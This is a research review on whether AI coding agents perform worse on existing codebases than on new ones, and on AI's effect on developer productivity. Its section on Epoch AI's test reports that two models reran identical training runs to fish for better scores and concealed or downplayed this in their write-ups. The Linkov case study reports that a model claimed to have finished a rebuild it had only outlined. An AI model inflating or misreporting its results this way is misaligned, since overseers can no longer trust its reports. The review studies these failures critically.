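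Some demonstrations are much larger. METR (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 recreate two card-based video games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, as text programs. The researcher who ran the test estimated that writing either game to the same standard would have taken 2 to 8 weeks. The model's attempts cost about $20 and $6. Both games were mostly playable, but Slay the Spire had a confusing map and lacked many events, and some of Balatro's cards and vouchers didn't work. METR had left most characters, decks and progression features out of the specifications. When it asked for the complete games, the first version of Slay the Spire had obvious flaws and the first version of Balatro was unplayable.

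In July the researcher looked at Slay the Spire more closely and found further problems that probably only an experienced player or a careful examination would reveal. The researcher generally felt that models' work often looks good at first and worse on closer inspection. Maintainers had a similar experience when they reviewed changes that had passed the tests, but here the agent had written everything itself. Part of the shortfall that maintainers see in existing projects is therefore probably a general weakness of agents' code.

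The agent had a lot of help with the games' design. METR's researcher supplied written specifications, and detailed public wikis described nearly every rule. *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task* summarises a case from the MirrorCode benchmark in which Opus 4.6 had even more help. It rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that would have taken a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. It couldn't read the original code, but it could run the original program on any input and see the output. Hundreds or thousands of tests then checked whether the new program's output matched exactly.

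Demonstrations like these show that agents can write a large program when its intended behavior is already settled. They are weaker evidence about greenfield projects where the agent has to decide what the program should do. In MirrorCode, the agent also had much better feedback than it would get when working with most old code.

### Why one score can't be subtracted from another

A single model's scores vary widely even among software benchmarks, so subtracting its score on one benchmark from its score on another gives an unreliable estimate of the brownfield gap. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1, 74.1% on DeepSWE 1.1 and 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4, a later version of the same benchmark. Models' rankings also change between benchmarks. Cognition's SWE-2 beat Astra on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 92.8%,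 but scored less than half as much as Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.

Scoring rules account for some of the variation in scores. Claude Code scores 41.6% on NL2Repo-Bench if every passing test counts, but 4.8% if only complete libraries count. FrontierCode gives no credit to a change that fails one blocker, even if it meets every other criterion. A difference between the 41.6% and a FrontierCode score would therefore mostly reflect whether the benchmark gives partial credit.

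The benchmarks' instructions differ just as much. In one Terminal-Bench 4 task, the agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions list features the agent can leave out, describe what the hidden tests check, and require the new code to be at least 5,000 times faster. FrontierCode's maintainers deliberately leave details out of their instructions. An agent that did well on the Terminal-Bench task and badly on FrontierCode might be good at greenfield work or just good at following complete instructions.

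Contamination can affect either side. The original fixes in SWE-bench are public, but so are the libraries that agents rebuild in NL2Repo-Bench.

Anecdotes don't settle the question either. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that Anthropic's latest model has built an operating system from scratch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the model with helping the company's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", which are brownfield work. Neither achievement shows how the model would have done on an equally hard task of the other kind.

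### The same agents on both kinds of task

A fairer comparison keeps the agent the same and changes only the task. Wang and colleagues came close to this, although their aim was to test a new method. They ran the same five agents on NL2Repo-Bench and on FeatureBench, where an agent adds a feature to an existing repository, typically about 800 lines of code. The table compares the results on FeatureBench's full set of 200 tasks with those on NL2Repo-Bench.

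| Agent | Tests passed, existing code | Tests passed, new library | Tasks completed, existing code | Tasks completed, new library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 37.1% | 26.4% | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Claude Code | 41.1% | 41.6% | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 43.4% | 35.5% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| RTADev | 46.1% | 41.3% | 13.0% | 6.7% |
| CodeSpec | 49.9% | 46.6% | 14.0% | 7.7% |

On existing code, four of the five agents passed a larger share of the tests, and all five completed a larger share of the tasks. Taken at face value, these results suggest that agents change software at least as well as they build it. But most of the differences in tests passed are small. Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and only OpenHands's difference is clearly larger than chance would produce.

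Whether agents do worse on existing code than on new code also depends on the size of the new libraries included. The smallest, at under 1,500 lines, are closest in size to FeatureBench's features. On those, Claude Code passed 62.0% of the tests, 21 points more than on existing code, and the other four agents scored 12 to 20 points higher than on existing code. On new libraries of over 4,000 lines, all five did much worse than on existing code.

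Matching tasks by lines of code isn't enough, because 800 lines may take a person longer in an existing repository, where they have to read the old code first, than in an empty folder. If the extra reading slows people as much as it hurts agents, there is no brownfield gap even among the small tasks. Wang and colleagues didn't time people on either benchmark, so their results can't show whether it does.

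The share of tests passed may also overstate how well agents do on existing code. It counts only tests that failed before the change, so breaking a feature that used to work doesn't lower an agent's score. In one task, agents had to add a feature to MLflow, a tool many researchers use to track machine-learning experiments. Two of them wrote most of the pieces but left several connections between modules missing or wrong. As in the optimiser example, the hard part was fitting the new code into the rest of the system.

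CodeSpec, the method Wang and colleagues were testing, addresses this problem. The agent first works out how the parts of a feature should connect, then turns that design into automatic checks that it runs as it writes the code. Compared with Mini-SWE-Agent, a very simple scaffold, CodeSpec raised the share of tests passed by 6.5 percentage points on existing code and 11.1 points on new libraries. An explicit design may help more with a new library because an existing repository already supplies part of the design.

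ProjDevBench allows a second comparison, because some of its projects come with a partly written program and others start from nothing. Lu, Zhang and colleagues tested 16 combinations of agent and model. Every combination scored lower on the tests when it started from nothing, by an average of 16 points. The gap ranged from 0.1 points for Claude Code with GPT-5 to 39 points for Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Pro.

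This too favours existing code, but the tasks are badly matched. Judging by the averages, 15 projects came with code and five didn't. One of the 15 is called "A+B Problem", while the five include the bookstore and the contest-ranking system. A half-written course project is also a poor stand-in for brownfield software, since nobody uses it and its missing parts show the agent where to work.

The AI review of rule-following is weak evidence in the other direction. Nine of the 16 combinations followed the rules better when they started from scratch. Lu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents may find it harder to follow the rules when they also have to understand and fit in with someone else's structure. One group had only five projects, so the difference could easily be chance.

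*Benchmarking Coding Agents on New vs Legacy Codebases*, a talk by Linkov (2026), is closer to ordinary industrial work, but it is a case study, not a controlled test. Linkov leads machine learning at Wisedocs, which processes medical claims. The company's software was spread across more than ten repositories, some of it was over six years old, and developers avoided touching it. In 2025 the company began rebuilding it in a single new repository.

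Linkov later gave newer models a limited part of that job, reproducing some of the old system's behaviour with a new tool for coordinating tasks. OpenAI's o3 had originally needed three hours of back-and-forth and made ten major mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed one correction, and Claude Opus 4.8 essentially succeeded at the first attempt. Linkov then gave GPT-5.5 the whole rebuild. After about ten minutes it reported that it had finished, but the some 2,000 lines it had written outlined the system and left out the actual models.

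The limited job shows agents getting better at work that depends on old code. The larger job could have failed because of the old code, the job's size or the vague instructions, and Linkov had no equally large greenfield job to compare it with. After the rebuild, some features that used to take months shipped in under a week, which suggests that the old code had been a serious obstacle. But the coding tools had also improved in the meantime, and more developers were working in the new repository.

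### An experiment that would isolate the gap

A proper test would use pairs of tasks that require the same behaviour. In one version, the agent would add a feature to an existing system, such as duplicate removal to an old data loader. In the other, it would build a small standalone program with that feature, such as a new loader that removes duplicates. The instructions would be equally detailed for both, and the agent would see the same number of tests. The researchers would use private code to avoid contamination.

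Hidden tests would check the feature in both versions. For the existing system, they would also check that everything depending on it still worked, including other teams' programs that the agent hadn't seen. Experienced engineers would then review the results without knowing whether an agent or a person had written them. Both agents and people could revise their work.

The two versions still wouldn't be equally hard, so skilled people would have to attempt both. The gap would probably look larger if those people were the existing system's maintainers than if they were newcomers. Let *h* be the number of hours a person needs for a task and *p* the agent's chance of success. Let *B* be 1 for the brownfield version and 0 for the greenfield one. The researchers could then fit this equation, using natural logarithms on the left:

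log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · log₂(*h*) − *g* · *B*

Here *a* reflects the agent's general ability, and *b* is how much its odds of success fall each time the human time doubles. The brownfield gap, *g*, is how much further the odds fall when the code already exists and the human time is the same. The agent's time horizon is the value of *h* at which *p* is 50%, so its brownfield horizon is its greenfield horizon multiplied by 2 to the power −*g*/*b*.

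Suppose that *b* and *g* are both 0.6. At the task length where the agent succeeds on half of the greenfield tasks, it would succeed on 35% of the brownfield ones. In this example, a 15-point difference in scores corresponds to a time horizon that is half as long on existing code.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap when success rates are near 50%, the experiment would need about 400 unrelated tasks of each kind. Pairing two versions of the same task, one of each kind, would reduce that number, because an agent that fails one version is more likely to fail the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two results, about 200 pairs would be enough. At FrontierCode's rate of 40 hours of a maintainer's time per task, preparing those pairs would take about 16,000 hours, or eight years of one person's work.

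A cheaper design would use a single software system and vary only what the agents know about it. One group of agents would get the code with its documentation, its tests and a list of the programs that depend on it, and another would get the code alone. The difference in results would show how much hidden constraints reduce agents' performance, but not how agents compare with people.

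## Does AI speed up developers less in old codebases than in new ones?

AI probably speeds up developers less in old codebases than in new ones, at least with the tools of early 2025. In the one study that splits its results by project age, AI raised output on old projects by at most half as much as on new ones. But that study wasn't an experiment, and its data come from before agents were widely used. Developers can also gain less from AI on old code for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability, such as already knowing the code well or having to wait for reviews.

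### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known result is that AI slowed developers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR ran a trial with 16 developers, who listed 246 issues from open-source projects they already worked on. The researchers randomly chose which issues the developers could use AI for, and the developers recorded how long each took. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with the leading models of the time. On average, the repositories were ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had five years' experience with them.

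Developers took 19% longer to complete issues when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off in their predictions, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's work or doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it by hand.

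The trial included only experts working on their own mature projects, so it can't show whether the age of the code caused the slowdown. Becker and colleagues noted that their result was consistent with large speedups on small greenfield projects or in unfamiliar code. The issues were also short, because developers split larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where they could. Agents have improved so much since early 2025 that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

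METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial covered 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, it estimates a cut of 4%, with a confidence interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

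METR considers these estimates unreliable because the design depends on people agreeing to do half their tasks without AI. More developers than before declined to take part on those terms. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, and the true gain was probably larger. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble saying how long a task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nonetheless concludes that newer models cause "material acceleration".

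The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. If old code were the main obstacle, they should have gained more than the returning developers, but their estimated gain was smaller. This is only weak evidence against a brownfield gap. The two groups' gains differ by about one standard error, which chance could easily explain, and the missing tasks may have affected one group more than the other.

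### Perceived and measured speed

The developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust self-reports, including those from AI labs. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4-fold to twofold, depending on how the question was worded.

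METR had expected speed to rise more than value, because AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even when they matter little. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, even though the project doesn't need one. But the value estimates may be too high as well. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. It could examine the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was far from random.

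Records of people's work with agents avoid some of these problems. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, and METR divided that estimate by the time people actually spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, since people choose AI for tasks that suit it. In a small sample of one person's work, tasks they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time.

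The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may have understated how much AI can help people who work this way. Neither the survey nor the session records distinguish new code from old.

### New and old projects compared

Yegor Denisov-Blanch, who studies software productivity at Stanford, compared AI's effect on developer productivity in old and new codebases in a 2025 conference talk, *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* His research group has the code histories of more than 600 companies, mostly from private repositories. The comparison covers 136 teams in 27 of those companies. The table shows how much AI increased their output.

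| Task complexity | Greenfield projects | Brownfield projects |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30–40% | 15–20% |
| High | 10–15% | 0–10% |

Denisov-Blanch presents these as rough guidelines. The slides for a later talk, *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?* (2025), give the range for simple greenfield tasks as 30–35% in one place and 35–40% in another. According to the slides, the data are from the first quarter of 2025, so the table is weak evidence about current agents.

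At the midpoint of each range, AI raised output on simple tasks by 35% in new projects and 17.5% in old ones. On complex tasks, which are closer to replacing an optimiser, it raised output by 12.5% in new projects and 5% in old ones. Complexity made more difference than project age: the gain in new projects was 22.5 percentage points lower for complex tasks than for simple ones, while the gain on simple tasks was 17.5 points lower in old projects than in new ones. If the "complex" tasks in old projects were harder than those in new ones, difficulty explains part of the apparent effect of age.

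In this study, output means the functionality that a team's code changes deliver. Ideally, a panel of 10 to 15 experts would independently rate each change for quality, maintainability and the time it would take to write. That is too slow for millions of changes, so the group built a model that imitates the panel. According to the slides, the model's ratings correlate with the experts' at more than 0.85. The model also identifies rework, meaning changes to recently written code.

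This is a better measure than counting pull requests. At one company, pull requests rose by 14% after it adopted AI, but output rose by only 1% and rework grew 2.6-fold. Across all the companies, Denisov-Blanch estimates that AI increases the code developers deliver by 30–40%, but that fixing the resulting bugs reduces the net gain to 15–20%.

The measure still misses work that leaves no trace in the code. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) said that most of the effort on old applications goes into understanding what to change, and an expert who sees only the few new lines may underestimate that effort. Rework may also be hard to identify in a new project, where nearly all the code is recent. And a rating of the code can't show whether users needed the feature.

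The comparison's main weakness is that nobody assigned teams or tasks at random. Teams on old projects may differ from teams on new ones in skill, programming language or how much they use AI. Denisov-Blanch said that it was still unclear why AI sometimes lowered productivity, and that the figures apply only to companies. Denisov-Blanch expected much larger gains for personal projects built from scratch.

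The condition of the code may matter more than its age. In a later talk, Denisov-Blanch compared 46 teams that used AI with 46 similar teams that didn't, and found a median gain of about 10%, AI Engineer reports. The group also scored each team's code on qualities such as tests, documentation and modularity. Differences in that score accounted for about 40% of the variation in gains from AI (R² = 0.40), according to AI Engineer. Tidy code may make AI more useful, but skilled teams may also be better at both keeping code tidy and using AI.

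A randomised comparison would give stronger evidence. *Vibe Coding*, a research review from August 2026, found no study in its collection that broke down AI's effect on productivity by the age of the codebase. It calls for an experiment in which people do identical tasks in new codebases and in ones that are five to ten years old.

### Newcomers to an old codebase

Old code doesn't always prevent a large speedup. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add two similar features to an unfamiliar web application, one without AI and one with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot, the students finished the first of three steps in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it.

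The students didn't understand the application any better with Copilot. On a quiz about how the code worked, they averaged 7.3 points out of 15 after using Copilot and 7.9 without it, a difference well within chance. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but scored only 5 on the quiz. Students who scored higher tended to go back and inspect the code they had just added. Those who skip this step may miss a hidden constraint.

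Every student worked without Copilot first, so some of the speedup probably came from knowing the application better the second time. That familiarity should also have raised the quiz scores, which makes the quiz result more striking. Qiao and colleagues were replicating *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), which had only ten students. The application is also a poor stand-in for a lab's research stack, since it had only 3,818 lines of code. The average repository in METR's first trial was almost 300 times as large.

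### From writing code to releasing it

Even if AI greatly speeds up coding, a project may not progress much faster. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) studied open-source projects that began accepting pull requests from agents, mostly in mid-2025. They compared how each project changed after adopting agents with how similar projects changed over the same period. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, agents increased commits (saved sets of changes) by 36%. In 117 projects that had already used AI-assisted code editors, the increase was 3%, with a margin of error from a 14% fall to a 23% rise.

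The code became harder to follow in both groups. A standard measure of its complexity rose by 35% in the projects that were new to AI and 43% in the others. These estimates are less certain than they look because complexity had already begun to rise in the second group two months before the agents arrived, which suggests the comparison projects weren't a perfect match.

The study is poor evidence about the effect of a codebase's age. The projects that gained most were older on average (4.2 years against 3.3), but they were also smaller and less popular. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the busier projects had already benefited from AI editors and were also harder to coordinate. Their data can't separate those two explanations.

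Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026 and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more versions of their software.

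Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified, one-step version of their model shows how strong the effect is. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort, both equal to 1 before AI. If the two matter equally, the software a team releases is:

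*Y* = (0.5*X*⁻³ + 0.5*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *X* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises by 24%. If the amount of code were unlimited, *Y* would rise by only 26%.

Release counts may understate progress, since a project that releases monthly can put more into each version. The developers also chose when to adopt AI, and may have done so just before they got busier, although the matching reduces that problem. Demirer and colleagues didn't compare old projects with new ones, and their data leave out most companies' internal software. But review and release work is usually lighter in a project with no users, so the same bottleneck could make AI seem less useful on old code even if AI wrote old and new code equally well.

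### Why AI may save less time on old code

A simple model helps to separate the possible causes. Suppose a developer would need *h* minutes to do a task alone. Instructing an AI and checking its work takes *r* minutes, and the result is good enough with probability *p*. If the result isn't good enough, the developer does the task by hand. The average time with AI is then:

*T* = *r* + (1 − *p*)*h*

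AI saves time only if *r* is less than *p* times *h*. The table gives four made-up cases.

| Case | Time alone (*h*) | AI's success rate (*p*) | Instructing and checking (*r*) | Time with AI (*T*) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer to the code | 240 min | 60% | 40 min | 136 min | −43% |
| Expert in the code | 60 min | 60% | 40 min | 64 min | +7% |
| Newcomer, AI less reliable | 240 min | 40% | 40 min | 184 min | −23% |
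| Newcomer, slower checking | 240 min | 60% | 80 min | 176 min | −27% |

The same AI cuts the newcomer's time by almost half but slows the expert down. The last two cases look nearly the same in a study that measures only total time, although the AI has become worse at the work only in the case where it is less reliable.

METR's first trial provides moderate evidence that AI helps less in old codebases because the developers there are experts. All the developers in the trial worked on mature code, but AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they already knew well. One developer, who had never used a particular Git feature, estimated that a task involving it would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a codebase, saw no way for an agent to do better there. The evidence is limited because the developers rated their own familiarity,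 and METR collected those ratings for only half of the tasks.

Comparing trials doesn't isolate the effect of old code either. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which developers worked 56% faster with a weaker AI. The task was closer to greenfield work, but the participants also lacked long experience with the code.

Experts can still gain a lot from AI when the task is long. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. In August and September 2025, one engineer with four years' experience of the bank's systems used AI agents to build a platform for digital signatures. The bank had planned for four people to work on it for 18 weeks, but the engineer finished in nine weeks, using an eighth of the planned labour. The project passed all 113 integration tests, which check that parts of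 a system work together.

The comparison is with a plan that may have been too generous, and the engineer helped carry out the research. Much of the work was building new services that had to connect to old systems, so it was only partly brownfield.

The bank project also gives some evidence that AI is less reliable in old codebases. The most frequent source of rework was undocumented rules about how the old systems exchanged data, and the engineer's knowledge of the bank was essential for catching mistakes. Developers in METR's first trial had similar trouble. One explained that a model would lack the context to keep a line of code that handled an unusual case of compatibility with older versions. Others found that AI made more mistakes in large files or edited unrelated code.

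These reports describe a real weakness but don't measure how large it is. Unwritten knowledge makes the expert faster and leaves the AI without information it needs, so it lowers both *h* and *p*.

Developers in METR's first trial spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's work, which is too little to explain the slowdown by itself. Review may take more time across a whole project, because other people do some of it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) found that after GitHub Copilot was introduced, less experienced contributors to open-source projects produced more code, while core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. Copilot was an early assistant, and agents can produce far more code for people to review.

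Organisations also add delays that have little to do with programming. At the bank Itaú, each piece of work kept taking 15 to 20 days from start to finish even as the engineer's output per hour rose more than fivefold. Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute this to fixed testing periods, accessibility checks and handovers to other teams. An AI lab may have fewer such requirements than a bank, but a change to shared training code can still wait for another team's approval.

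More reliable agents would reduce the first two problems faster than the third. If the success rate in the table rose to 95%, the expert would need 43 minutes instead of 60, and the newcomer 52 instead of 240. Each would spend 40 of those minutes giving instructions and checking the result.

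## How well do agents carry out AI research on existing code?

Agents can do much of the programming in a small AI research project, but they rarely invent methods that beat existing ones, and experts have rejected much of their open-ended work. Most of the failures that researchers have traced come from poor judgment or bad use of time and computing power, and few clearly come from trouble with existing code. This is only weak evidence against a brownfield gap, because the tests mostly use small, tidy repositories that nobody else depends on.

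### Rebuilding part of a paper's code

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoExperiment, a benchmark that varies how much of a project's code an agent has to write. It removes one to five functions at a time from the code behind four machine-learning papers. The removed functions average 26 lines. The agent gets the rest of the code, the commands that run the experiments, and the paper without its numerical results. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the results. It passes only if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces.

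An agent would only have to run existing code if none were missing, but would have to rebuild the project from the paper if all of it were, which is close to greenfield work. The table shows how agents using four different models did when little code was missing. The last column squares the pass rate for one missing function to give the expected rate for two, assuming that an agent's success on one is independent of its success on the other.

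| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing | Two missing, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions missing, most of the models passed almost no tasks.

Agents score higher when more of the code already exists, but they also have less to write, and a single mistake fails the whole task. If success on each function is independent, most of the drop between one missing function and two is expected, and chance could explain much of the rest, since there were at most 100 tasks at each level. Under the same assumption, an agent that gets 36.5% of single functions right would get five right only 0.6% of the time. The falling scores are therefore good evidence that errors compound, but weak evidence about whether existing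 code helps or hinders an agent.

The mix of papers also changes as more functions go missing. One paper supplies 33 of the 85 functions. It accounts for 39% of the tasks with one function missing and 86% of the possible combinations of five. If its code is unusually hard, this shift alone would lower the scores.

A second experiment is better evidence that existing code helps. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o do the tasks without the paper. With one function missing, it passed 34.1% of them, almost as many as the 35.3% it passed with the paper. It could often work out what the missing function should do from the surrounding code. With four functions missing, it passed none without the paper.

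Agents also tended to imitate the surrounding code more than they followed the paper. Imitation works better here than it would with Muon, because the original programmers wrote the surrounding code to fit the missing function.

On their first attempt, agents produced code that crashed 69.4% of the time. A crash can come from misreading the surrounding code or from an ordinary programming mistake, so the crash rate is only a rough sign of how much difficulty agents have with existing code. Agents repaired the code well enough to run in 29.1% of runs, but only 18.6% of runs ended with correct results. In the other 10.5%, the repaired code ran but gave wrong answers, much like the silent bugs in training frameworks. AutoExperiment catches these errors by comparing the output with known correct results, which a researcher testing a new idea doesn't have.

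Being able to run code and respond to errors made a large difference. GPT-4o passed 8.3% of tasks when it had to follow a fixed series of steps and 35.3% when it could choose its next step. Allowing five attempts at each task raised this to 48.2%, counting a task as passed if any attempt succeeded, but someone would have to recognise the correct attempt.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and each attempt was limited to 30 minutes and one dollar. Current agents would surely score higher. The finding that one piece of code often reveals what another should do is more likely to last.

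### Extending a published project

Researchers more often add something new to a repository than restore something missing. RExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Edwards, Lee and colleagues, has 12 tasks in which an agent adds a new experiment to an existing paper's code. Experts wrote the instructions, so the agent doesn't have to choose what to study. Even with extra hints, the best of the nine agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. Because the agents failed to carry out a given idea in existing code, these failures are more relevant to the brownfield gap than most failures in research benchmarks. But the agents are now old, and RExBench has no matching tasks that start from scratch.

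*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) removes the idea as well. It uses five papers that won recognition at conferences in 2025, on topics such as reinforcement learning and explaining predictions from time series. It deletes the new method from each paper's repository but keeps the data, the evaluation scripts and the baselines (the earlier methods the paper set out to beat). An agent has to devise its own method, add it to the code and beat the baselines. The five projects contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which test the method on a different dataset or in a different setting.

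An agent using GPT-5 beat the baselines in only one of 15 runs, by 11.5%. That run, on time series, also beat the method in the original paper. With so few runs, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%. On average, it produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, and found that they too failed often but occasionally produced excellent results. These agents were state of the art in early 2026, and several generations of models have come out since.

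The failures that kept recurring had little to do with old code:

- The agents were overconfident about weak ideas, which is a failure of judgment.
- They were impatient, managed their time and resources badly, and struggled to coordinate experiments running in parallel. The GPT-5 agent's results stopped improving after about nine hours.
- They ran out of context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A large repository can cause this, but so can a long record of experiments.

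The completion rate may be low partly because agents had trouble with the code. A sub-task counts as complete if the agent gets a valid result, however poor, so an agent with a bad idea could still have completed all 39. Results could be missing because agents ran short of time or because they couldn't make their method work with each dataset's code.

ResearchGym's design also makes trouble with existing code less likely. Garikaparthi and colleagues cleaned each repository by hand and installed the software it needed, so that a missing library wouldn't look like a lack of research ability. That is sensible for a test of research, but it removes some of the work that a brownfield gap would affect.

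### Making existing training code faster

Agents do much better when they can measure progress with a single number. In a pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people worked with AI to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active work. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

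This is direct evidence that newer models help more with at least one kind of work on existing research code. It doesn't show how much AI speeds people up, because everyone had AI. It also doesn't show what an agent would achieve alone, because people supplied some of the judgment.

A script is also much easier to change than a training framework that several teams use, and measuring how long it runs is quick and takes little compute.

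### Inventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on a test covering a whole research project, from the first idea to the analysis of results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a pretrained language model. Each had a starting codebase and 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, but no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the SDPO paper.

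On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training time and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If random variation gives each run's score a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will beat the average run by about 1.5 points, even though the method is no better. Records of the models' reasoning show that both knew repeating runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned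 them only briefly in its write-up, while Sol did not mention its own.

The models failed to find a good method mainly because of poor research judgment. The reruns also wasted computing power, and people would have to check everything the models produced because their reports were misleading. These problems don't depend on the age or condition of the code.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched its published result. Astra got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate test, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it also fell short. They conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, not just coming up with them.

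This part of the test resembles the optimiser example, since the agent has to add a known method to an existing training program. The models may have misunderstood the program, chosen bad settings or given up too soon. It is hard to tell from the scores which of these happened, because a good method with a silent bug looks like a bad one. Comparing the agent's version with the original on the same data and settings, much as TTrace does, would show whether the code was at fault.

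Agents can also finish the engineering and still produce unconvincing research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This suggests that the agents' main weakness is judgment, although research code can run to the end and still contain errors. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail.

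### METR's November 2026 update

METR's latest evaluation covers a wider range of work relevant to AI research. Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the 27-hour horizon would grow tenfold in a year. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

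In the same evaluation, the models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment. They failed to design useful AI evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Neither task requires changing existing code. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but people still do better on some of them.

One explanation for the difference is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use for tasks where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

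It may also be hard to train agents to work with hidden constraints, because automated tests can't reward an agent for respecting a condition they don't cover. If so, agents may improve more slowly at deep changes to old systems than at METR's tasks, which can be checked automatically. This could plausibly make a gap between greenfield and brownfield performance last, but METR's results don't establish that such a gap exists.

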